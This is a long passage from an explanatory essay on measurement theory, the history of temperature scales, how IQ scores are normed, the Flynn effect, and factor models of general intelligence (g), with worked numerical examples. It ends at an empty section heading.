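# Can intelligence and scientific progress be measured on a single scale?

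## What does it take for a number to measure something?

People commonly treat intelligence and scientific progress as amounts. They assume that one mind is more intelligent than another by some margin, and that science is advancing at some rate, perhaps more slowly than fifty years ago. Schools, armies and employers want such numbers to choose among people. Governments want them because they fund research in the hope of economic growth. Forecasters want them because they often predict machine intelligence by extending a trend in past scores.

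An IQ score expresses a test result as a position among people of the same age. Research productivity, a figure from growth economics, is a rate of growth divided by a number of researchers. Whether either is a measurement in the way a length is depends on what measurement requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* reports little consensus among philosophers on how to define measurement or on what sorts of things are measurable.

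These arguments often rely on two statistics, the standard deviation and correlation. The standard deviation describes how widely scores spread around their average. It is the square root of the average squared distance from that average. The scores 1 and 9 have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 4, while the scores 4 and 5 have an average of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Correlation describes how closely two sets of scores go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If vocabulary and arithmetic scores correlate at 0.5, then on the best-fitting straight line, a vocabulary score one standard deviation above average corresponds to an arithmetic score half a standard deviation above average. The correlation doesn't explain why the two go together.

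### Scales and the statements they support

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone can measure a human sensation. Its 19 members were still divided in their final report of 1940, which used a scale of loudness as its test case. Stevens, a Harvard psychologist who had helped create that scale, responded with a classification of scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He was willing to count any consistent rule for assigning numerals as measurement of some kind. The useful question was which kind, and that depends on how far one can change all the numbers without losing information.

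| Scale | Permitted rescaling | Example | A statement that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Anything that keeps the order | Mohs scale of mineral hardness | This mineral is harder than that one |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive number, add a constant | Degrees Celsius | These two rises in temperature are equal |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive number | Length in metres | This rod is twice as long as that one |

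On this view, a statement about the thing being measured is meaningful only if it stays true under every permitted rescaling. Water at 60°C has twice the Celsius reading of water at 30°C, but in Fahrenheit the readings are 140 and 86, a ratio of 1.63. The ratio depends on where the scale puts its zero, so it doesn't show that one is twice as hot as the other. The rise from 0°C to 30°C equals the rise from 30°C to 60°C on both scales (54 Fahrenheit degrees each time), so that comparison is about heat rather than the choice of scale.

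An ordinal scale carries less information, because only the order of its scores is meaningful. Suppose two pupils in one class score 1 and 9 on a test, and two in another class score 4 and 5. The first class has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. But any relabelling that keeps the four pupils in order is as good as the original, and taking square roots is one such relabelling. The scores become 1 and 3 in the first class and 2 and about 2.24 in the second, so the second class now has the higher average, about 2.12 against 2. A higher average of ordinal scores therefore doesn't by itself show that one class did better. Some comparisons do hold under every order-preserving relabelling. If the first class had scored 5 and 9 and the second 1 and 4, the first would always have the higher average, because its weaker pupil outscored the other class's weaker pupil and its stronger pupil outscored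 the other's stronger pupil.

Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, though he added that they are meant to approximate interval scales. Strictly speaking, psychologists should then not compute means or standard deviations from them, and his table also lists the ordinary correlation coefficient under interval scales. He didn't want to outlaw these calculations, which are often fruitful, but warned that their results are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. He seems to have stayed unsure, since his 1959 table, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw scores under "ordinal" and standard scores (scores restated in standard deviations from the average) under "interval", with a question mark.

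The physicist Norman Campbell was stricter, holding that order alone does not justify the use of numbers. His model case was length, where two rods can be put end to end and their combined length behaves like a sum. Nobody can combine two sensations or two intellects this way. In 1964, R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey found a way around this problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls additive conjoint measurement. Suppose two attributes jointly produce an effect, as the temperature and pressure of a gas produce its volume, and an observer can only rank the volumes. If the ranking meets certain conditions as temperature and pressure vary, it is enough to build additive scales for both. One condition is that whichever of two temperatures gives the larger volume at one pressure must do so at every pressure. A psychologist could therefore show that a mental attribute has equal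 intervals without combining minds, but the conditions have to be tested empirically, and the attribute may not meet them.

### Adding unlike things together

Most of the numbers people quote about intelligence or innovation combine several measurements. A composite index is a single figure made by weighting and adding different measurements. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) is a manual for building these indices, and focuses mainly on those that rank countries on innovation and competitiveness.

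Suppose two candidates sit a mathematics test and a language test. A scores 80 and 40, and B scores 50 and 65. With equal weights, A is ahead by 60 to 57.5. With a weight of 0.4 on mathematics and 0.6 on language, B is ahead by 59 to 56. The order flips when the weight on mathematics crosses 5/11, or about 0.45, and the four scores give no basis for choosing a weight above or below that. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because changing the units of a test can have the same effect as changing its weight. If the examiners had marked the language test out of 150 instead of 100, the same answers would have earned A 60 and B 97.5, and a plain sum would have put B ahead by 147.5 to 140.

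*Alternative versions of the global competitive industrial performance ranking* (2016), which re-examines a United Nations ranking of industrial countries, points out that anyone who adds indicators together has to show that adding them makes sense and then justify the weights. Multiplying the indicators raises the same problems, because it amounts to adding their logarithms. The Index of Economic Well-Being, for example, combines consumption, wealth, equality and economic security. According to CSLS's *An Assessment of Weighting Methodologies for Composite Indicators* (2012), its makers switched to equal weights after critics said it was biased against sustainability. Such a change can be made without any new facts about a country's well-being.

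Weights don't matter when one candidate dominates another, meaning that they are at least as good on everything and better on something. If a new candidate, C, scores 45 in mathematics and 60 in language, B beats C on both tests. B therefore comes out ahead under any positive weights, and under any relabelling of either test's scores that preserves their order. Dominance needs no common unit and no interval scale, which is why *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* (2024), a survey of such methods, recommends it for ordinal data such as reports of well-being.

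However, dominance leaves many pairs unranked, such as A and B or A and C. An ordering that ranks some pairs but not others is called a partial order. More tests leave more pairs unranked. If test scores were unrelated to one another, the chance that one of two people picked at random beats the other on every test would fall from one in two with two tests to one in 512 with ten. Positive correlations between tests raise that chance.

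*Sampling of multiple variables based on partial order set theory* (2019) describes the usual way to turn a partial ranking into a complete one, which is to list every complete order that respects the known relations and average each candidate's rank across the list. *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* counts average rank among several established methods. With only A and B, there are two such orders and the candidates tie. Adding C, who ranks below B but can't be compared with A, gives three orders (A-B-C, B-A-C and B-C-A), and B's average rank is now 1.33 against 2 for A. B now ranks above A, although neither candidate's answers have changed. Forcing a complete ranking therefore introduces a new arbitrary choice, even though dropping the weights removed one.

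### Measurement, summary and cause

Composite numbers can still be useful. A number can measure one attribute, usefully summarize many, or stand in for a cause, but evidence that it does one of these is not evidence that it does another.

A school average is a summary. It is a good one if it helps people predict or decide without losing too much detail, even if nothing inside the pupil corresponds to it. Measurement requires more, though how much more depends on one's philosophy. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a concept is nothing more than the operations used to apply it, so length by ruler and length by light pulse are strictly two concepts. On that view, each intelligence test would measure its own intelligence, and no test could be wrong about it. Realists reply that scientists speak of error and work to reduce it, which makes little sense unless there is a true value.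 Michell (2004), in *History and Philosophy of Measurement*, gives a strict version of realism in which to measure is to estimate the ratio between a magnitude of some attribute and a unit of it. Magnitudes of the attribute must then really stand in ratios to one another, and a consistent scoring rule does not ensure that they do.

We test whether a quantity causes something by changing it and seeing whether the effect follows. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring rain. Temperature passes this test. In 1798 Count Rumford used horses to spin a cannon-borer in a box of water, and the water boiled after two and a half hours without a fire. An egg would have cooked in that water as it does on a stove, because it makes no difference to the egg how the water was heated. By contrast, Candidate A can gain ten points on the equally weighted total through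 twenty more marks in either mathematics or language, and the two gains are unlikely to have the same effect on an engineering degree. Anyone who claims that a rise in an index caused something has to show that it doesn't matter how the index rose, or else identify which component was responsible.

### How temperature became a quantity

Temperature is the most encouraging precedent for turning a rough ordering into a real scale. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, describes how slow and messy that process was.

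People first judged temperature by touch, which is unreliable. Lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has just been in hot water and warm to one that has just been in cold water. The thermoscope, which *Evolution of Temperature measurement* (Machin, 2024) dates to the late 1500s, improved on touch by showing the expansion of a fluid. But a thermoscope, as Chang uses the word, can only rank temperatures. To assign numbers, instrument makers needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on Chang's book, lists candidates such as melting butter, the greatest summer heat and the cellars of the Paris Observatory.

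The boiling point of water was a less reliable reference point than it had seemed. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the air, and the water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled, explosively. Granados Mateo explains in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that the steam above the water, at a standard pressure and in suitable vessels, was a better standard.

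Fixing two points on a scale does not determine the values between them. Makers marked 0 and 100 on thermometers of mercury, alcohol and water and divided the space evenly, but the instruments gave different readings in between. When the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one read 26. All three put these temperatures in the same order but differ on which intervals are equal, so they agree as ordinal scales but not as interval scales. Nobody could settle which was right by checking how evenly mercury expands with temperature, because that check requires a thermometer already known to be reliable. Ernst Mach concluded that there was no fact of the matter until people chose a standard fluid.

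De Luc tried to find out which fluid made the most accurate thermometer. He mixed hot and cold water in known proportions, calculated what the mixture's temperature should be, and checked which fluid's reading came closest. When the calculation gave 40 on his 80-degree scale, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. But the calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, which John Dalton and others denied.

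In results published in 1847, the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of one type agree with each other when he varied their construction. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made with one sort of glass read 360.5°C and one made with another sort read 354°C, according to the NYU notes. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within about 0.3 degrees. This was an advance, but agreement among thermometers of one type does not show that their readings are correct, and a thermometer filled with another gas differed from the air thermometer by almost three degrees.

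The ratio scale for temperature came from theory. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, considered an ideal engine that takes heat from a hot body, turns part of it into work and passes the rest to a cold body. In 1854 he defined the ratio of the two temperatures as the ratio of the two quantities of heat, T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂. If the engine takes in 400 units of heat and passes on 300, the hot body is four thirds as hot as the cold one, whatever fluid is in the thermometer. On this scale, water at 60°C is about 10% hotter than water at 30°C, and changing the size of the unit doesn't change that percentage.

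Some choice remained even here, because Thomson had proposed a different scale in 1848. On that scale, every degree corresponds to the same amount of work per unit of heat, and steps that are equal on it are unequal on the 1854 scale. Nobody could build the ideal engine either, so Thomson and James Joule forced real gases through a narrow opening and used the small temperature changes to work out how far an air thermometer departs from the ideal. The corrections in the NYU notes stay under half a degree between 0 and 300°C. Joule and Thomson's results depended on ordinary gas thermometers, so the procedure was in a sense circular. In 1887, Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier showed how to feed the corrections back in and repeat the calculation, so that the readings approach the absolute scale. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration, in which people start from a standard they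 know to be imperfect and use it to build the one that corrects it.

The measurement of hardness developed similarly. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which scratches which, and later methods of testing allow a ratio scale, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* points out. In *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011), Sherry argues that temperature is a better model for thinking about mental attributes than the axioms of measurement theory are. He credits Joseph Black's work, around 1760, with making it possible to tell a thermometer from a thermoscope. This history shows that an attribute first measured on an ordinal scale can later be measured on a ratio scale, but a history of success doesn't show how likely that is for other attributes. Thomson could define a ratio of temperatures because he had a law connecting temperature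 to heat and work, which physicists could measure by other means. A scale of intelligence or of scientific progress would need a similar law.

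## How is an IQ score made, and is it an amount of anything?

The publisher of an intelligence test converts a person's number of correct answers into an IQ score by comparing it with other people's. The score is therefore primarily a rank, and not necessarily an amount of anything.

### From answers to points

The Wechsler scales have been the most popular IQ tests worldwide for more than half a century. The current adult version, the WAIS-5, came out in 2024. Its full-scale IQ is based on seven subtests, in which test-takers define words, say what two things have in common, copy patterns with blocks, complete visual patterns, balance pictured scales, put digits in order, and quickly match symbols to numbers (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024, *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*).

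The examiner totals the points on each subtest. A total of 40 means little by itself, because it depends on how many items the makers wrote and how hard those items are. The publisher therefore gave the test to a norming sample of 2,020 people between February 2023 and January 2024. The sample closely matched US census figures for age, sex, ethnicity, education and region, and had 180 people in each age band up to 69 and 100 in each band above that. A new test-taker's total on each subtest becomes a position among people of the same age. The publisher combines the positions from the seven subtests and ranks the result in the same way.

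The last step converts a percentile into an IQ using a normal curve, which is symmetrical and bell-shaped. On this curve, 84% of cases fall below one standard deviation above average, and about 98% fall below two. IQ is 100 plus 15 times the number of standard deviations above average, so someone at the 84th percentile gets 115 and someone at the 98th gets about 130.

This conversion produces a bell curve whatever the raw scores look like. Suppose the person at the 50th percentile has 40 raw points, the person at the 84th has 44 and the person at the 98th has 60. The gaps are 4 and 16 raw points, but each becomes 15 IQ points. The same procedure applied to household wealth would give the households at those percentiles scores of 100, 115 and 130, although the second gap in money is far larger than the first. The bell curve of IQ scores is therefore no evidence that intelligence itself has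 a bell-shaped distribution.

Older tests calculated IQ differently. Alfred Binet, who devised the first widely used intelligence test in Paris in 1905, reported results as a mental age, the age at which an average child does equally well. Later psychologists divided mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100, so an eight-year-old who performed like an average ten-year-old had an IQ of 125. This ratio doesn't work for adults, because average performance stops rising with age. A 40-year-old who did as well as an average 20-year-old would have an IQ of 50, despite performing about as well as other 40-year-olds. Nor does anything show that a mental age of ten represents twice the ability of a mental age of five, although the ratio looked more meaningful than it was because ages have a true zero. Binet himself had said that intellectual qualities form a classification or hierarchy. According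 to Michell (2012), Lewis Terman, who adapted Binet's test for American use, scribbled "meaning?" in response, and the objection went no further.

### What the score can support

The full-scale score on the WAIS-5 has an average reliability of 0.97. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that doesn't come from random error. The typical error in one person's score is the standard deviation times the square root of one minus the reliability, or 15 × √0.03, which is about 2.6 points. The 95% margin is roughly twice that, so a score of 100 has a margin of about 5 points on either side. When 201 people took the test twice, about a month apart, their scores correlated at 0.93. Using 0.93 as the reliability widens the margin to nearly 8 points, because it also reflects changes in the person from one month to the next.

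IQ scores are very precise by the standards of psychology. But this precision only means that the scores are repeatable, and a repeatable score could still be a blend of several abilities.

The margin is also of little use for very high scores, because the norming sample includes few or no people who score that high. In an age band of 180, about four people should score above 130. In the whole sample of 2,020, fewer than three should score above 145, and the chance of finding at least one person above 160 is about 6%. The publisher can only produce scores that high by extending a curve beyond the people it tested. An IQ of 200 would correspond to one person in about 76 billion, which is many more people than are alive.

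It makes no sense to call someone with an IQ of 140 twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70, because the zero on the IQ scale is arbitrary, as it is in degrees Celsius. Test publishers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, which puts zero 6.67 standard deviations below the average. If they had set the average at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, the same two people would score 767 and 300, a ratio of about 2.6 instead of 2.

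### Is ability a quantity?

Although IQ scores can't be compared as ratios, IQ could still be an interval scale, on which equal differences in score are equal differences in ability. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 115 to 130 are equal distances on a normal curve, but the test's publisher chose that curve. The two steps can be equal amounts of ability only if ability is a quantity.

Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, distinguishes the scientific task of showing that an attribute is a quantity from the task of building a procedure to estimate it. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, argues that specialists in mental testing have skipped the scientific task. He calls their field pathological because they accept an untested hypothesis without realizing it, and he blames the wish to look scientific and the competition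 for research money. Even if he is wrong about these motives, he could be right that the evidence for a quantity is missing.

Michell's argument depends on the difference between order and quantity. An ordering requires only that if Ann is more able than Ben and Ben is more able than Carl, then Ann is more able than Carl. A quantity must also have levels that add up, so that the difference between Ann and Ben is an amount of ability that one could compare with other amounts. Psychologists have theories that explain why one test item is harder than another, but he points out that no theory explains what would make one item require exactly twice as much ability as another.

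The main argument for treating ability as an amount comes from item response theory, which models the answer to each item instead of the total score. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, each person has an ability a, each item has a difficulty d, and the probability of a correct answer is e^(a−d) / (1 + e^(a−d)). When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. It is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 88% when it is two units above. If the model holds, a unit of ability has the same meaning everywhere on the scale, because it always multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7.

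The Rasch model is closely related to the conjoint measurement of Luce and Tukey, with ability and difficulty in place of temperature and pressure. We can therefore test whether ability and difficulty really add. Suppose three people have abilities p, q and r, three items have easiness x, y and z, and the chance of success rises with ability plus easiness and depends on nothing else. If p does at least as well on y as q does on x, then p + y ≥ q + x. If q does at least as well on z as r does on y, then q + z ≥ r + y. Adding these inequalities and cancelling q and y gives p + z ≥ r + x, so p must do at least as well on z as r does on x. This rule is called double cancellation, and data that break it count against an additive scale. Michell adds that some of these comparisons follow from order alone. The informative ones compare an abler person on a harder item with a less able person on an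 easier item.

In *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) answered a version of the charge that Michell had published in 2000. They concede that it applies to classical test theory, the older approach, which defines a person's true score as their average over endless imaginary repetitions of the test. No data could contradict that definition. But item response models make predictions, and researchers regularly reject models that don't fit the data. Borsboom and Mellenbergh accept that testing a model's fit never tests the assumption of quantity alone, since it also tests the assumptions that only one ability is at work and that the curve has the right shape, but scientists in every field test several hypotheses at once.

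They also argue that intelligence could be a real quantity and still fail double cancellation. One item might be harder than another for highly intelligent people but easier for everyone else, if highly intelligent people tend to give it a more complicated answer than the one the examiner counts as right. In their view, measurement means finding someone's position on an attribute that exists independently of the test, and additive responses are convenient but not required.

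Michell doesn't find good fit very persuasive, because test makers usually reach it by discarding the items that fit badly. He also describes a paradox. If examiners could remove all error, each person would solve every item up to their own level and none above it. These results would rank people and items but would not show how far apart they are. In the Rasch model, the distances come entirely from how often people succeed or fail against expectation, so better testing conditions would turn an apparent measurement back into a ranking. The paradox is weaker if chance is part of how people think rather than a flaw in the testing conditions. A psychological theory would then have to explain why chance takes the form the model assumes.

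Supporters of the Rasch model object to Michell's standard. *In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement* points out that with enough data any attribute will fail the cancellation tests, because no behaviour depends on exactly one trait. The standard would then rule out psychological measurement forever. This seems a good reason to keep the test but ask how large the departures are, instead of demanding that there be none.

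A more pragmatic reply doesn't depend on what ability is. If every 15 IQ points go with roughly the same improvement in school marks, the points work as equal steps for predicting marks, and that may be all a user needs. Susan Embretson, whom Michell quotes, defends item response models similarly. She grants that psychological attributes have no natural unit, but argues that equal intervals in the model still have a uniform meaning for the chances of solving items. The weakness of the pragmatic reply is that the steps are equal only relative to the outcome measure chosen. A score that rises in a straight line with income can't also rise in a straight line with the logarithm of income, and school marks may not have equal steps themselves.

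Neither side has directly confirmed that mental ability is a quantity, and they disagree mainly about how much this lack of confirmation matters. An employer who wants the ten highest scorers needs only their order, but someone who says that a population has gained three points is assuming that points are equal across the scale and over time.

### When a whole population's scores change

Performance on IQ tests rose through most of the twentieth century. Average scores on newly normed tests don't show the rise, because the publisher resets the average to 100 with each new edition. Researchers detect it by giving one test to successive generations, or by giving the same people an old test and a new one and finding that they score lower on the new one. The rise is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. In the United States it was about three points a decade.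 *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* gives a worldwide range of two to four points a decade, with gains about twice as large in fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) as in crystallized intelligence (using acquired knowledge).

These numbers are hard to believe if taken literally. At three points a decade, scores rise 30 points in a century, so an average person from the start of that century would score 70 on the norms at its end, which is around the level at which clinicians diagnose intellectual disability.

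Part of the answer may be that the relation between test scores and ability changed. Measurement invariance means that people of equal ability have the same expected score on each subtest, whichever generation they belong to. In the usual model, a subtest score is a baseline, plus ability multiplied by the subtest's loading, plus error. If average ability rises by one standard deviation, the average score should rise by 0.8 standard deviations on a subtest with a loading of 0.8, and by 0.4 on one with a loading of 0.4. If the second subtest's average also rises by 0.8, something other than that ability has raised it. For example, scores on a vocabulary test could rise without any change in ability if one of its words was rare in 1950 but common on television by 1990.

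Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, checked this condition in five sets of test results: three Dutch sets, including adult Wechsler scores from 1967 and 1999, and two from earlier publications. They concluded that invariance did not hold across generations, with bias in some subtests but not in others. The gains therefore can't all be gains in the abilities the tests are meant to measure, though some of them may be.

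Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, found a similar mismatch among 1,187 American twins tested between the ages of 7 and 15, from 1957 to 1999. The gains differed across subtests, but not strictly in proportion to each subtest's loading on the general factor, the part that all the subtests share. Subtests of visual and spatial reasoning rose more than their loadings predicted, and verbal ones rose less. Visual and spatial gains were larger than verbal gains when the researchers compared editions of the test, but slightly smaller when they compared generations.

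The rise in IQ scores has since slowed in some countries and reversed in others. Winter and colleagues report that 186 people averaged 101.6 on the previous adult Wechsler test and 99.7 on the WAIS-5, which implies a rise of only 1.2 points a decade. A separate group of 98 sixteen-year-olds showed the same rate. But the publisher had cut the full-scale score from ten subtests to seven and reduced the combined share of working memory and processing speed from 40% to 28.6%. Scores have risen by different amounts on different subtests, so the new mix could by itself change the apparent rate.

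The rate has serious consequences in American courts, because in 2002 the Supreme Court barred the execution of people with an intellectual disability. Winter and colleagues describe a prisoner who scored 80 in 2024 on a test with norms 16.5 years old. The standard correction of three points a decade lowered his score to 75, low enough for a diagnosis under his state's rules. A correction of 1.2 points a decade would have lowered it to 78, above the limit.

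Dworak, Revelle and Condon (2023) are among those who have reported an American reversal, in their case from an online sample of adults. According to Winter and colleagues, they caution that a generation with higher scores is doing better than another on similar tests but isn't necessarily smarter. Averages can also hide opposite trends. In a study of more than 10,000 American adolescents cited by Winter and colleagues, scores rose by about 3.5 points a decade among those with IQs above 130 and fell by 4.9 among those below 70.

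The strongest evidence of a real decline comes from Germany. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports that reasoning with figures fell by 4.7 to 5.2 IQ points a decade. Measurement invariance held, so a change in how the items relate to ability is unlikely to explain the drop. But students may have tried less hard on every item, which would look the same in the model. The result also covers only one kind of reasoning.

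Results from Austria show why one figure for all of intelligence can mislead. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* compared about 200 air force pilots and air traffic controllers who took the tests in different years between 1992 and 2016. Verbal fluency scores rose by 0.32 points a year while verbal analogy scores fell by 0.30. An average of the two would show almost no change, though the group was small and highly selected. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, another Austrian comparison covering 2005 to 2018, found that scores rose while the correlations between tests weakened. Some researchers interpret this as a gain in separate skills but not in general ability. Giangrande and colleagues warn against inferring this directly from the correlations, because their strength also depends on other features of the model.

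### Practice and schooling

An individual's score can also change without a comparable change in ability. People between 16 and 69 gain an average of 3.7 points when they retake the WAIS-5 after about a month. Winter and colleagues describe a boy whose score on the nonverbal half of a children's test rose from 74 to 86 in nine months, while his verbal score fell from 73 to 70. They attribute the rise to practice, since puzzles of this kind are no longer new to someone who has taken the test before.

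Schooling is a harder case, because it is supposed to improve people's thinking. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* reports that Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 142 estimates from 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people, and found that a year of education raises IQ by roughly one to five points. The estimate depends on the method and on the stage of schooling. One method compares children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but have had different amounts of schooling. According to *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, this method gives a gain of 5.23 points for starting school a year earlier. The gain is 2.06 points for an extra year of basic education and 1.20 for a year of higher education.

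The figure for higher education is the least certain, because those studies compare people with similar earlier scores, and the earlier scores contain error. Among people with the same score at 16, those who go on to university may already have been somewhat more able than the test showed. If so, they would score higher later even if university taught them nothing. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* finds a smaller effect after allowing for this error.

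The evidence that basic education raises IQ scores is better. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a study of more than 100,000 men who took an IQ test on entering military service at 19. Each extra year of school added about 3.7 points. Because the timing of the reform was close to random, this is good evidence that schooling caused the rise.

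Schooling didn't necessarily raise intelligence by 3.7 units. Schools teach vocabulary and arithmetic directly, and they give children years of practice at taking tests. If schooling had raised a single underlying ability, scores should rise across the subtests in proportion to their loadings, and children should also do better on problems nobody had taught them. But the total score could rise just as much if children improved greatly at only a few skills, so the total alone can't show which happened.

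## Why is intelligence summarised by one factor?

An IQ score adds up results on tasks as different as defining words and copying patterns with blocks. Psychologists' main defence of this is that people who do better than average on one mental test tend to do better on the others. When every test in a set correlates positively with every other, they call the pattern a positive manifold. People in this debate disagree about how much follows from these correlations, but few now deny that they exist.

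### Spearman's single factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared children's schoolwork with their ability to tell apart similar sounds, lights and weights. Some went to a village school near his house in Berkshire, and others to a preparatory school that mainly trained boys for Harrow. He improvised his estimates of intelligence from examination results adjusted for age, teachers' opinions of who was bright, and, in the village, the oldest girl's ranking of her schoolmates by common sense.

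The correlations below are from the preparatory school. Those for pitch (telling two notes apart) and music are based on only 22 boys, who were all taking music lessons.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

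With one exception, the figures fall or stay level down each column and along each row. Spearman concluded that all these activities draw, to different degrees, on "some common fundamental Function". He added that it might be a group of functions and declined to say what it was. Psychologists now call it the general factor, or g.

In Spearman's model, a test score is the test's loading times g, plus a part specific to that test, or x = λg + s. Scores and g are both in standard deviations from the average. The specific part, s, includes random error and is uncorrelated with g and with the specific part of any other test. The loading, λ, is therefore the correlation between the test and g. Two tests can correlate only through g, so their correlation is the product of their loadings. Four tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 would correlate as follows.

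| | A (0.8) | B (0.7) | C (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (0.7) | 0.56 | | |
| C (0.6) | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| D (0.5) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Researchers observe the correlations and must infer the loadings from them. Factor analysis, a family of methods for doing this, describes many correlations in terms of a few latent variables (quantities inferred from scores rather than observed). With tests A, B and C alone, A's squared loading is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42, or 0.64, which recovers the loading of 0.8. But three loadings can usually be found to match three correlations, so a good fit with only three tests is weak evidence for a single factor.

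A fourth test makes the model easier to refute, because four loadings now have to match six correlations. The A–B correlation times the C–D correlation must equal A–C times B–D, and also A–D times B–C. In the table all three products are 0.168. *A Gaggle of Gs* (Tredoux, 2025), which takes Spearman's side in his later disputes, explains that Spearman used equations of this kind to test for a general factor. Spearman's school data come fairly close to satisfying them. Multiplying French–pitch by English–music gives 0.65 × 0.51 = 0.33, and multiplying French–music by English–pitch gives 0.57 × 0.54 = 0.31.

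The strict model fails when a battery (a set of tests given together) contains tests that resemble each other. If C and D were both arithmetic tests, they might correlate at 0.50 instead of 0.30. The first product would then be 0.28 while the other two stayed at 0.168, and no set of four loadings could reproduce the table. Spearman himself compared two Latin exercises with two French ones and calculated that about a quarter of what each pair had in common was peculiar to that language. He therefore limited his law to activities that are "at all dissimilar". Larger batteries made the problem impossible to avoid. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), notes that the correlations left over after removing g were too large to be due to chance, and he doubts that anyone still defends the model in its original form.

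### Several abilities, or one above several

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone responded by using several factors instead of one. According to *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a blog post written in reply to Shalizi, Thurstone claimed in 1938 to have a test of seven independent abilities: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, spatial visualization, associative memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. Spearman and Hans Eysenck reanalysed his data and found that the seven were not independent. Thurstone later accepted that a hierarchy with g at the top might be the best description.

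Data can't always settle a dispute like this, because different sets of factors can imply exactly the same correlations. Suppose a battery has two verbal tests and two spatial tests. Tests of the same kind correlate at 0.64, and tests of different kinds at 0.32. Each row of this table reproduces those correlations, apart from rounding.

| Description | Loadings of each verbal test | Loadings of each spatial test |
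|---|---|---|
| Two abilities that correlate at 0.5, and no g | 0.80 on verbal ability | 0.80 on spatial ability |
| g and two narrower factors, all unrelated | 0.57 on g, 0.57 on a verbal factor | 0.57 on g, 0.57 on a spatial factor |
| Two unrelated abilities, h and i | 0.77 on h, 0.21 on i | 0.21 on h, 0.77 on i |

In the last row, a verbal and a spatial test correlate because each also depends a little on the other's main ability (0.77 × 0.21 + 0.21 × 0.77 = 0.32). The psychologist Eric Turkheimer uses a similar example in his 2007 Cato Unbound essay *The Fundamental Intuition* to argue that whether correlations are positive and how many dimensions are needed to explain them are separate questions. Tests can all correlate positively while depending on two, or twenty, unrelated abilities.

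Turkheimer adds that sets of ability tests have never been one-dimensional, even in the earliest research. Spearman's Latin and French exercises support this, although his table of six subjects looks nearly one-dimensional. Turkheimer argues that once describing the data takes a second dimension, g is like longitude, a convenient line on a map that someone could have drawn in another direction. He accepts that g is useful, especially for broad predictions.

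Most psychologists who accept g now put it at the top of a hierarchy. John Carroll, who reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data for a book published in 1993, arranged abilities in three levels, with the narrowest at the bottom, a few broad ones in the middle and g at the top. He settled on three levels because they were economical and fitted the data. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll scheme combines his work with Raymond Cattell and John Horn's division of ability into fluid and crystallized. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026), in *More Than "Just 1 g"?*, explain that the scheme's middle level usually has four or five abilities, though some versions have more. Processing speed and short-term memory are typically included alongside fluid and crystallized ability. Horn rejected a general factor at the top, although the scheme bears his name.

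A test's loading on g in such a hierarchy is its loading on the broad ability multiplied by that ability's loading on g. The test with the highest g loading therefore doesn't necessarily measure the broad ability closest to g. This explains an odd pattern that Sarraf and colleagues discuss. Fluid ability is often statistically indistinguishable from g, yet vocabulary tests, which measure crystallized ability, tend to have the highest g loadings of any single tests. For example, if a puzzle test loads at 0.7 on fluid ability and fluid ability loads at 1.0 on g, the puzzle test loads at 0.70 on g. If a vocabulary test loads at 0.9 on crystallized ability and crystallized ability loads at 0.85 on g, the vocabulary test loads at about 0.77 on g.

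### What algebra guarantees

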